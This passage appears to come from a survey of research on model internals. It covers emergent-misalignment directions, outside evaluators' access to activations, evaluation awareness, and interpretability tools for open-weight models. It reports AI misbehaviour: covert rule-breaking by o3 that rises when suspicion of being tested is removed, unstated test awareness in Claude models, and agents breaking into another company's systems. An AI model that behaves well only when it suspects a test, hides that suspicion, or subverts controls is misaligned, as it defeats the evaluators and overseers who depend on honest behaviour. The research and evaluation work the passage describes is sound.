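Soligo and colleagues (2025) then looked for a direction in the activations of similar models. They averaged the activations over misaligned answers and subtracted the average over aligned ones. For example, if those averages were (4, 2, 4) and (1, 2, 0), the difference would be (3, 0, 4), or (0.6, 0, 0.8) after scaling to length 1. Wang and colleagues report that adding the direction made an aligned model misaligned, and that deleting it from the activations made many different fine-tuned models more aligned. The last result matters most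 because a direction found in one fine-tuned model also affected others.

In a later study, Nadaf examined versions of Qwen2.5-14B that Turner and colleagues had fine-tuned. Separately trained versions shared a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for the baseline. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Nadaf also looked for directions in the model before fine-tuning. He gave it the same answer twice, once after a system prompt describing a reckless speaker and once after one describing a careful speaker, and recorded how the activations differed.

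Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning prevented the misalignment, and adding them to the original model caused it at a rate of up to 45.4%. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it is less surprising that the behaviour didn't spread to other topics.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three versions of the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. In each version, they identified the five attention heads (separate units within the attention layers) that contributed most to the misalignment direction. Three of the five were the same in all three versions. They then replaced the output of those five heads with that of the original model. The table gives the share of misaligned answers in both studies.

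| Fine-tuned model | Intervention | Before | After | After a random intervention of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaf: Qwen2.5-14B | Directions removed throughout training | 27.7% | 0.0% | no change |
| Haseeb and Tahir: Qwen2.5-3B, medical | Five heads replaced | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Same model, financial | Five heads replaced | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Same model, sports | Five heads replaced | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

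The results for the heads come from only nine prompts, with 16 answers each. They suggest that the three versions share part of a mechanism, but a good deal of misalignment remained, especially in the medical version.

### The comparison nobody has made

In both the GPT-4o and open-model studies, narrow training on bad answers causes bad behaviour on unrelated topics, and researchers can strengthen or weaken that behaviour by adding or removing a direction. The direction also seems to exist before fine-tuning. OpenAI's dictionary came from the base model, and Nadaf found his directions in the model he was about to fine-tune. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's activations on a test question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards.

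None of these studies measures how closely OpenAI's toxic persona feature matches Soligo and colleagues' direction. Cosine similarity can compare directions in fine-tuned versions of one model because they start with the same axes, but it can't compare directions in GPT-4o and Qwen, whose axes are unrelated and whose activations may differ in number of dimensions. One could instead run the same texts through both models and check whether the two readings correlate, but only OpenAI could supply the GPT-4o readings.

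OpenAI's researchers learned a dictionary of directions from unlabelled text, then picked out the ones that affected misalignment. Soligo and colleagues started from answers already labelled as aligned or misaligned. The average difference between the two groups could combine toxicity, sarcasm and the loss of the assistant persona in a single direction.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to bridging the gap. It applied OpenAI's method to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, using public sparse autoencoders. It compared each misaligned model with one trained on good answers in the same domain, so that changes caused just by training on medical text, for instance, would cancel out. OpenAI had compared its misaligned models with the original GPT-4o.

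Training on bad medical, legal or security advice produced misalignment rates of 16.7% to 35.0%. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation became stronger, while features for refusal and the assistant's identity became weaker. Both changes match OpenAI's findings. In Gemma 3, adding one jailbreak feature to an aligned model produced misaligned answers 62.1% of the time, and the researchers call this feature similar to the toxic persona. In Gemma 2, subtracting another feature brought the misaligned models' rates close to 1%.

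The comparison with GPT-4o is based on the kinds of text that activate the features and the answers those features produce. It makes a shared mechanism more plausible but does not show that the features are the same. Only about a fifth of the features that Vetter and colleagues selected caused misalignment, and how much a feature changed did not predict its effect. In Gemma 2, the three strongest features each produced a different kind of misalignment.

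### Where the open models differ

The original insecure-code experiment transfers to other models much less reliably than the bad-advice versions. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated it on 12 open models and found a consistent effect in only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with over 200 billion parameters. Training on reckless medical advice instead made all 12 misaligned, but medical advice is much closer to what their test measures. A small open model trained on medical advice may therefore be a poor substitute for GPT-4o trained on code.

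In Nadaf's test on Qwen2.5-14B, models trained on ordinary insecure code did not give misaligned answers more often than those trained on the security-course control data. The rates were 1.8% to 5.2% for ordinary insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% for the control. Nadaf did find the expected difference in the first training step, which shifted the model slightly more towards misaligned answers for ordinary insecure code. But the first step on harmless chat data shifted it further than either, so this measurement doesn't isolate what is specific to insecure code.

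The training method also matters. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that insecure code made Qwen2.5-32B broadly misaligned when the researchers used LoRA, but not when they fine-tuned all the weights. LoRA moved the activations towards the misalignment direction, while full fine-tuning moved them away from it. This may not hold for other models or data, since *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* says that Turner and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with full fine-tuning.

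### Other explanations

Overtraining is one alternative to the persona explanation. Schreiber and Goldstein found that open models trained on insecure code had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before they became misaligned, and that stopping early often avoided the misalignment. With medical advice, misalignment appeared after models had learned an average of 38.6% of the task, and no model could retain 90% of the task while avoiding it. Overtraining may explain much of the code result, but it does not explain the medical one well. It is also compatible with the persona account, since extra training could strengthen the persona.

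Another possibility is that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep its personas distinct, rather than strengthening a particular bad one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a test to distinguish these explanations. Researchers would train a model on harmful data while also training it to preserve each persona's original answers to a questionnaire. If the assistant still became harmful, the effect would not require a general collapse of the personas.

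Nadaf considers a third explanation, in which training happens to alter directions that serve both the narrow task and unrelated behaviour. If so, spreading a fixed number of bad examples over more topics should weaken the effect. If the model is instead inferring what sort of character it should be, spreading them should strengthen the effect, because bad behaviour on several topics is stronger evidence of a bad character. In Nadaf's experiment, training on four topics together produced more misalignment than the combined effects of training on each separately could explain. This result favours the inference explanation, but the experiment covered only one 14-billion-parameter model.

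The persona explanation also does not fully explain results with human-written data. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the misalignment features and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. OpenAI likewise found no clear case of emergent misalignment in models trained on flawed human-written answers, and the toxic persona feature was not very active in those models. Exposure to the right kind of character is evidently not enough to cause misalignment, so the question-and-answer format or some property of machine-written text must matter too.

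All these explanations are harder to compare because the studies use different tests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the prompts, and that models with similar rates can behave quite differently. The 6% for GPT-4o and the 40% for a 14-billion-parameter open model therefore don't show that the open model was more misaligned.

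### What the fine-tuning service offers researchers

Fine-tuning access made the discovery possible because it let outsiders change GPT-4o's training data and compare the results with controls. It does not let them follow the training closely. Schreiber and Goldstein saved their open models every five steps, but they could not do this with GPT-4o through OpenAI's service. This prevented them from testing early stopping on GPT-4o, so they reduced the learning rate to 3% of the default. The change removed 76.5% of the misalignment and retained 97.7% of the task performance.

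OpenAI's phase-out of fine-tuning is already affecting research, before the final cutoff in January 2027. OpenAI closed the service on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it. Since 2 July, it has also refused new training jobs from organisations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. A laboratory that published its results in 2025 and then stopped using its fine-tuned models can no longer train a new one.

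OpenAI also plans to shut down existing fine-tuned models based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano on 23 October 2026. Customers who still have access can continue the work on GPT-4.1, in which Dubiński and colleagues also found emergent misalignment. But only OpenAI can check whether a toxic persona feature is active in that model.

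## What outside evaluators gain from deeper access

OpenAI could let outside evaluators look for the toxic persona feature in GPT-4.1. Developers already give a few organisations more access than ordinary customers get, usually to test a model before its release. These organisations include Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers or users; METR, a nonprofit that measures how much a model can do on its own; and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body.

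Most of the extra access has been to more text, such as a model's raw reasoning trace, or to a model with fewer restrictions on what it will write. Experiments on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, show most clearly what evaluators could learn from activations.

### What evaluators have seen

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report that Google supported, says that UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. It is hard to tell from this count what the testers could do. Charnock and colleagues point out that UK AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. A week leaves little time to design new tests or to find out whether a surprising result came from the model or from a fault in the test.

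In some recent evaluations, including work by METR, outside evaluators could read raw reasoning traces. These traces can help them tell whether a model failed a dangerous task because it lacked the ability, refused, or deliberately held back. Outside evaluators have also tested models without their usual safeguards. According to comments in the forum thread *Model access for third-parties*, METR has said publicly that OpenAI gave it this kind of access to GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo did not have equivalent access to Claude Fable, where classifiers still restricted requests about AI research.

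Outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company's systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests run this late could not have caught the problem behind the incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

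After that incident, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. More access would have helped them little without more time.

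None of these accounts mentions activations. Reasoning traces and answers written without safeguards are both still output.

### Removing suspicion from o3's reasoning

Evaluation awareness makes this distinction important. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, its test results will be better than its conduct in ordinary use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark have all reported that their models speculated about being in a test. But a model could mention a test without behaving differently.

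Apollo and OpenAI checked whether the speculation mattered in OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The primary report is *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025). They measured covert actions, meaning misbehaviour that the model hides, such as secretly breaking a rule. They then edited o3's reasoning traces and measured how often covert actions followed:

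- When they removed reasoning about being in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%.
- When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is better evidence than a correlation between suspicion and good behaviour. The two starting rates differ, presumably because the researchers removed suspicion from traces that contained it and inserted it into traces that did not. If so, removal brought the first group almost exactly to the second group's starting rate, while insertion moved the second group only about halfway to the first group's. Perhaps an inserted sentence affects the model's behaviour less than suspicion that develops over several steps of its reasoning.

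An outside evaluator could take part in this experiment only because the developer worked with it. Ordinary customers cannot edit o3's reasoning and have it continue from the edited version. The experiment did not need access to activations, but deleting a sentence about a test from the reasoning may not remove that information from the model. If o3 still suspected a test after the edit, its rate of covert actions without any suspicion could be higher than 24.2%.

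### Suspicion that never reaches the text

Anthropic looked for signs that Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being evaluated without saying so, and reported the results in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. Its researchers used probes built from contrasting sets of prompts, along with the verbalizer from a natural language autoencoder. They found unstated evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. Anthropic had the access needed for these measurements, which Apollo Research cites but did not take.

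If both rates refer to the same transcripts, someone reading a thousand of Mythos Preview's transcripts would find a test mentioned in about 8. The internal readings would flag another 65, though these are less certain. A probe trained on test-like and ordinary prompts might respond to artificial-sounding text even when the model does not represent the situation as a test. A verbalizer's descriptions of a model's suspicions are also hard to check, as with Opus 4.6. The same doubt applies to a later Anthropic result, in which descriptions from natural language autoencoders showed signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time although the model's output never mentioned it.

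Anthropic therefore also inhibited directions related to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. This suggests that the models were using the information, although steering can also make a model behave worse by disturbing it. The result would be more convincing if inhibiting random directions by the same amount had no such effect.

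A model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested could distort the results. In an invented example, a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it suspects a test and in 30% when it does not. It suspects a test in 50 of 100 runs, but its output mentions this in only 20 of those 50.

- An evaluator who sees only the behaviour measures a rate of 20%.
- An evaluator who can read the traces sets aside the 20 runs that mention a test. The other 80 still include 30 in which the model silently suspects one, so the measured rate is (30 × 10% + 50 × 30%) / 80 = 22.5%.
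- An evaluator with a perfect reading of the activations can set aside all 50 suspicious runs and gets 30%.

Probes are imperfect, and the suspicious runs may differ from the others in ways that also affect behaviour. Still, reading traces corrected only a quarter of the error in this example, and an evaluator with only traces could not tell how much error remained.

### The argument for white-box access

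Casper and colleagues made a broader case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). As Hurel and colleagues summarise it, evaluators can try only a limited number of inputs, and their assumptions affect which ones they choose. If they then try to explain the model's behaviour from its outputs, they may misidentify its cause. Access to internals helps evaluators explain the behaviour. It also helps them search for inputs, because they can attack a model more effectively when they can see its internal state than when they can only query it.

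In a May 2026 post written with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which studies AI auditing, Apollo Research added an argument based on models' ability to recognise tests (evaluation awareness). Safety training may teach a model not to express a harmful goal while leaving its representation of that goal intact, so the model would look safe to someone who reads only its outputs. Apollo therefore asks that evaluators get access to activations by default whenever they can reasonably suspect that a model is hiding its abilities or recognising tests, even if the model rarely mentions being tested.

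What evaluators gain from access to activations depends largely on whether activations are harder to manipulate than text. Apollo asserts that signals in the activations are harder to suppress through training than outputs are, but describes no experiment that shows this. The Mythos Preview figures are consistent with the claim but don't prove it. A developer that trained a model to score well on one probe might just teach it to represent the same thing in a way that the probe misses.

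Apollo also wants evaluators to assume that evaluation awareness is always present and always affects black-box results. This may be a sensible precaution, but the evidence does not establish that much. The o3 experiment shows a large effect in one model on one set of tests, and 6.5% is far below "always". Apollo also has a stake in its recommendation, since it would receive the access. These objections do not undermine its basic point that an evaluator who sees only text cannot tell whether a model has no suspicion of being tested or has one it does not express.

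### Theft, secrecy and cost

Developers worry that an evaluator with deep access could leak valuable information or have it stolen. Participants in the workshops behind Hurel and colleagues' report identified several routes, including theft of the weights, stolen login details and accounts that still work after an evaluation has ended. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who studies a developer's safety classifiers learns how to get around them, and that an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them.

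Anyone who receives a single full activation can learn the model's width by counting the numbers in it. OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Anthropic likewise withholds model architecture from the METR staff who now work in its offices. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when an assessment requires them.

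Secrecy also limits what evaluators can tell the public. Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to Reuters reporting in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The information a company most wants to protect is sometimes what readers need to judge the risk. Even the terms of access can be confidential. In *Model access for third-parties*, someone who works at METR was unsure how much they could say about which models METR could use without safeguards. Another commenter defended the secrecy, saying publicity would bring developers more requests for special access. Others objected that safety organisations should not make the companies' arguments for them.

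Giving evaluators deeper access mostly takes staff time. Anthropic once said that working with METR required "significant science and engineering support". A commenter on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, apparently from METR's side of that project, explains that Anthropic was rebuilding its deployment systems while METR needed the model to stay available. Staff on both sides also kept changing. A permanent arrangement could reduce these organisational problems. Experiments on activations would add work, because someone has to build tools that run them safely.

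### Letting evaluators in without releasing the weights

One remedy is for evaluators to work on the company's premises and hardware, using temporary accounts that show only what their task requires and record what they do. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that this allows deeper access under stronger security controls than testing from outside. Anthropic also keeps METR's embedded team separate from METR researchers who collaborate with the company on other projects, so information does not automatically spread throughout METR.

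Evaluators could also run experiments remotely. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that offer some grey-box and white-box tools without handing over the parameters. For example, an evaluator might send contrasting prompts to the developer's server, which would train a probe on the activations and return only the probe's scores on new prompts. The evaluator would not see the activations or be able to count the numbers in them. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer where software can process data that its users cannot inspect, could add protection. But they still require all parties to be online at once, and privacy-preserving tools in general need to become more efficient for computations of this size.

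Apollo Research proposes a simpler version for evaluation awareness. A developer that steers its own model away from recognising tests would offer outside evaluators its service with the same steering turned on, so they could compare answers with and without it. This would take little extra work once the developer had built it, but evaluators would have to trust that the developer had found the right direction unless they could try directions of their own.

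Apollo wants this to follow from a general rule of parity. Outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the developer's internal evaluation uses, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. For Mythos Preview, the rule would have entitled outside evaluators to repeat the probing and steering or to use equally effective tools. The commenter on METR's earlier work suggests a cruder rule for access to the model itself, under which at least one person at METR gets access whenever ten people at a developer have it. That rule would be easier to enforce, but it would not guarantee access to activations.

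### What the EU Code of Practice says

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how signatories can meet the AI Act's requirements for models that pose systemic risk. According to Apollo Research, Appendix 3.4 includes activations, gradients, logits and reasoning traces in the "adequate access" that in-house evaluators should have, as appropriate. Hurel and colleagues describe a commitment to give independent outside evaluators sufficient access, information, time and resources, including access to internal components of the model and versions without safeguards "where appropriate".

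The Code does not guarantee outside evaluators access to activations in every evaluation, and it does not specify when that access would be appropriate. It allows three standards: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative processes. Charnock and colleagues would place a limited view of activations under the state of the art, but full access to activations and gradients only under more innovative processes. They consider full access suitable for models with a sudden jump in capabilities, or when the decision to release a model depends on the results. Apollo asks regulators for guidance on what state-of-the-art access means, and wants the minimum to include activations. If it did, a company that gave evaluators only text would find it harder to argue that it had met the standard.

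### What the embedded evaluators receive

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting independent evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the companies' promise as employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. That access may or may not include activations, because some employees work with them every day and many never do.

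Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four partners. The table shows what the companies, the evaluators and the press have said about each arrangement.

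| Evaluator | Developer | Access described | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, six staff | Anthropic | Tools and systems comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | not mentioned |
| Apollo, six staff for four months | OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems | not mentioned |
| METR | OpenAI | Samples from checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | not mentioned |
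| Transluce, six weeks | OpenAI | OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations | not mentioned |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Model internals, including signals recorded during training | almost certainly |

Anthropic's risk assessors study activations, as the work on Mythos Preview shows, so METR may be able to as well. None of the reports confirms that it can, and the exclusion of model architecture could make this harder.

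ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's general list of what assessors may receive, which includes model checkpoints and source code. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, and anyone who could load one and run their own code on it could read every activation. But "access" to a checkpoint may only mean sending prompts to that version of the model. METR's terms, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), refer specifically to sampling, which produces text. Apollo has to assess whether reasoning behind an attempt to subvert OpenAI's controls would be detectable. It could do this much more thoroughly with activations, because a trace leaves out reasoning like Mythos Preview's unstated suspicions.

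Goodfire is the clear exception, since it specialises in interpretability and OpenAI says Goodfire will analyse model internals. *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, says Goodfire's researchers will have access to internal signals from training. They will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published later. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and the press has reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire may well learn more about the internals of a GPT model than any previous outsider, but it will not report mainly to the public, as an auditor would.

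Critics say that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale objects that assessors cannot read the company's internal messages and may talk only to approved employees. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for security, intellectual property or technical reasons.

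Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions for its staff. METR has promised that its report on Anthropic will describe the scope of its access. Those reports should show whether any of the evaluators could read activations and, if not, which questions they could not answer as a result.

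## Commercial chat models with public weights

How much outside researchers can learn about a commercial product from an open-weight model depends on how the public weights relate to the ones the company runs.

DeepSeek and Alibaba publish weights for models in the DeepSeek and Qwen families and can run the same weights in their chat services, so researchers may be studying the same model that the public uses. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma are open-weight models related to the companies' closed products. If researchers find a feature in gpt-oss, they still need separate evidence that GPT-5 has it.

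The model in a company's app may have different weights from the published model of the same name, because the company can update the app without publishing the new version. Parikh's forty questions are a simple way to check which model a service is running. DeepSeek's model names are especially easy to confuse. Alongside its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek released much smaller models that it made by training Qwen and Llama on R1's answers, a process called distillation. A feature found in one of these smaller models may not exist in R1.

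### Language and repetition features in Qwen

With *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team released sparse autoencoders for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. Each layer has its own dictionary of 32,000 to 128,000 entries, of which 50 or 100 are active at a time. According to Alibaba Cloud, the team trained the dictionaries on half a billion tokens from the models' pretraining data. OpenAI used 80 times as much text for its GPT-4 dictionary. Six of the seven models are base models, so only the dictionaries for Qwen3.5-27B describe a model in the form that chat users use.

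Much of the report concerns a fault that users can see, in which a model suddenly switches languages mid-answer. The Qwen Team found a feature for Chinese and tracked it in answers that unexpectedly switched to Chinese. In all five models they tested, including Gemma and Llama models, the feature's value rose over the tokens before the switch and peaked at the switch. They then subtracted multiples of the feature's direction from the model's activation just before the switch.

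Subtracting larger multiples of the Chinese direction prevented more of the switches, while subtracting the direction for an unrelated language had almost no effect. Because the subtraction took place at the final layer, where only the unembedding remains, the test shows that the direction raises the scores of Chinese tokens, but not what made the model switch to Chinese.

The team also tried to remove the fault by training. While fine-tuning base models, they added a penalty whenever a language feature was more active than usual on text in other languages. The table shows the percentage of answers that switched.

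| Model | Unwanted language | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the feature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Chinese | 0.81% | 0.22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Russian | 0.19% | 0.03% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Korean | 0.36% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese | 0.96% | 0.66% |
| Qwen3-8B | Russian | 0.16% | 0.07% |
| Qwen3-8B | Korean | 0.43% | 0.07% |

The penalty worked least well for Chinese in the larger model. The paper concludes that general ability did not suffer, but the results are mixed. In an experiment with less training data, Qwen3-8B lost about two points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and nearly three on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but gained more than two on a coding test.

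A second fault is endless repetition. To find the features involved, the team compared activations at the first and last occurrence of the same token in a looping answer, which ruled out differences between words as an explanation. Amplifying these features made normal answers repeat themselves, and suppressing them reduced repetition in answers prone to it. But the features were also active when a user asked Qwen to repeat an instruction, or when it copied out the options of a multiple-choice question. Labeling them "endless repetition" would therefore have been wrong, and penalizing them might have damaged a useful ability. Instead, the team steered the model into repeating itself during reinforcement learning, so that training included more examples of what to avoid.

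They had first tried the opposite, steering Qwen towards better solutions that it could learn from, but steering alone could not produce correct answers to problems that need several precise steps.

The team also used features to choose safety training data. They looked for safety-related features in Qwen3-8B that the existing examples never activated, wrote prompts about the subjects those features represent, and kept the prompts that activated them. A model trained on 4,000 real and 4,000 such synthetic examples handled 77.75% of harmful and harmless requests correctly, compared with 71.75% for a model trained on 8,000 real ones. Synthetic examples written without target features brought almost no improvement, so the targeting seems to matter. The whole gain came from refusing fewer harmless requests (20.5% instead of 34.5%), while harmful requests succeeded slightly more often (24% instead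 of 22%).

### Features for reasoning

Features for reasoning would be more interesting than features for Chinese, especially in DeepSeek's and Qwen's reasoning models, but they are harder to verify. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) assumes that each basic reasoning behaviour has its own direction. It trains a sparse autoencoder and takes the directions in the decoder as candidates, which it calls "reasoning vectors".

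A direction that is active whenever a model rechecks its work may only be responding to words such as "wait" or "actually", so calling it a "reasoning feature" assumes what a researcher would have to show. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examines this problem. One sensible control is to put the same words into text that contains no reasoning. If the feature is just as active there, it probably tracks the wording. Steering doesn't resolve the question, because a direction that makes a model write "wait" more often may lengthen its answers, and sometimes improve them, without representing any step of the argument.

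### What Gemma Scope 2 offers

Google covers its open models more thoroughly than Alibaba does. On 19 December 2025, Google DeepMind's announcement *Gemma Scope 2* introduced tools for the whole Gemma 3 family. The technical paper, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), describes dictionaries for five models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each layer has one dictionary for the attention output, one for the MLP output and one for the residual stream. The largest dictionaries have about a million entries.

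The release also includes transcoders for each layer and, for the two smallest models, cross-layer transcoders like those Anthropic used to trace the Dallas question through Claude 3.5 Haiku. Outsiders can therefore draw the same kind of attribution graph for a model they can fully inspect, although that model has at most a billion parameters.

Every dictionary has a version for the chat-tuned model. McDougall and colleagues made it by training the base model's dictionary further on Gemma's own answers to real users' prompts. Researchers can compare the two versions entry by entry to see what chat training changed, but some of the similarity comes from the procedure, since the chat version began as a copy of the base version.

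McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on how to measure the quality of a dictionary. In one of their tests, a language model writes an explanation of an entry and then must pick out, from a shuffled list, the texts that activate it. Rarely active entries tended to do better. One open problem they list is whether sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods on practical tasks. For some settings, they trained several dictionaries from different random starts, so others can check whether a feature appears each time.

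None of this work examines Gemini itself. InfoQ's *Google Releases Gemma Scope 2 to Deepen Understanding of LLM Behavior* (2026) describes the tools as designed to interpret "Gemini 3 models", but Google trained them on Gemma 3, which belongs to a separate model family. Outsiders' knowledge of Gemini's activations still comes from studies such as Google's work on misuse probes.

Google's tools also don't cover Gemma models after Gemma 3. Neuronpedia (2026), the platform that hosts many of these dictionaries, lists a set that David Chanin, an outside researcher, made for Gemma 4.

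### Activations in gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss comes in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. *gpt-oss, OpenAI's First Open Weights Models Since GPT-2*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that OpenAI stored most of the weights at about four bits each. This lets the smaller model run on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. Users can also read its full chain of thought.

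Neuronpedia's *GPT-OSS-20B* (2025) hosts dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for the smaller model. Andy Arditi released them in September 2025. Anyone can run new text through them, which OpenAI never allowed for its GPT-4 dictionary.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) includes an experiment on gpt-oss-20b that bears on how much a reasoning model resembles an ordinary chat model. It tests whether a model's answer is already set before the model writes any reasoning. The researchers trained probes to predict the final answer from activations just before the chain of thought. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

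In ordinary instruction-tuned models, the probes predicted the answer well, and steering could flip it. In gpt-oss-20b, the probes did considerably worse on every dataset except one about anachronisms, where the AUC was above 0.9. Steering gpt-oss-20b flipped hardly any more answers than pushing its activations in a perpendicular direction, even on the anachronisms dataset. So in that case the information was present early, but changing it made little difference.

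The researchers suggest that a reasoning model works out most of its answer during the chain of thought. The result fits that explanation, but gpt-oss is the only reasoning model in the comparison, and it differs from the other models in more than its reasoning. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a finding about Llama's answers would hold for a current GPT model with reasoning switched on.

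### Unusual tokens in gpt-oss and GPT-5

Of the studies of gpt-oss, *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) goes furthest in extending its analysis to a closed model. It uses gpt-oss's weights rather than its activations. Finke looked for traces of training data in the embedding matrix, the table that holds the starting list of numbers for each token, and then tested some of the same tokens on GPT-5.

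The same test could be run on both models because their tokenizers are mostly the same. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, the gpt-oss tokenizer extends o200k, which OpenAI also used for GPT-4o and o4-mini, with tokens for formatting chats, bringing the total to 201,088. Finke reports that GPT-5 also uses o200k.

He first calculated the length of each token's list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A list of (3, 4) has length 5. About 936 tokens had very small lengths, around 2. Most were reserved tokens or bytes that never occur in normal text. Training often includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If a token never appears, its list gets no updates that offset this shrinkage. For example, if weights hypothetically shrank by 0.001% per step, an unused list would keep only about 37% of its length after 100,000 steps.

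Finke suggests that these short lists might also reveal how many training steps OpenAI took, but that is much less certain. A list of length 2 could have started at 4 and halved, or started at 20 and shrunk tenfold. He proposes estimating the starting scale from how much the lengths vary, but shrinkage reduces the variation by the same factor as the average. A reader also objected that the argument depends on details OpenAI may not have disclosed. For example, if a model uses the same matrix for input and output, training updates even a token that never appears, because it keeps lowering that token's score.

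The English tokens with the longest lists included "accordingly" and "code", with lengths of nearly 250. Finke wonders whether OpenAI finished training with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, or whether training changes the words used in reasoning more than others, but he tested neither idea. Among tokens in other scripts, many of those with the longest lists were Chinese phrases from adult and gambling websites, and some were Abkhaz words. Unused tokens should have short lists, so the long ones suggest that these tokens appeared in gpt-oss's training data, although Finke can't fully explain why the lists are so long.

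He then asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", and it answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". It had lost the spelling but perhaps kept some of the meaning. Researchers call a token that causes such failures a glitch token.

Finke then ran a wider test on the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest lists in gpt-oss. He asked GPT-5, its mini and nano versions, and both gpt-oss models to translate each token and name its language, four times per model. Claude 4, which has a different tokenizer, served as a control and always answered correctly, so the phrases were not too obscure to translate.

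The published results have 49 rows. GPT-5 was right all four times in 18 of them and wrong all four times in 19. The larger gpt-oss model was always right in ten, and GPT-5 was right at least half the time in each of those. But GPT-5 was always right about six phrases that the larger gpt-oss model always got wrong, so failure in the open model was a poor predictor of failure in GPT-5.

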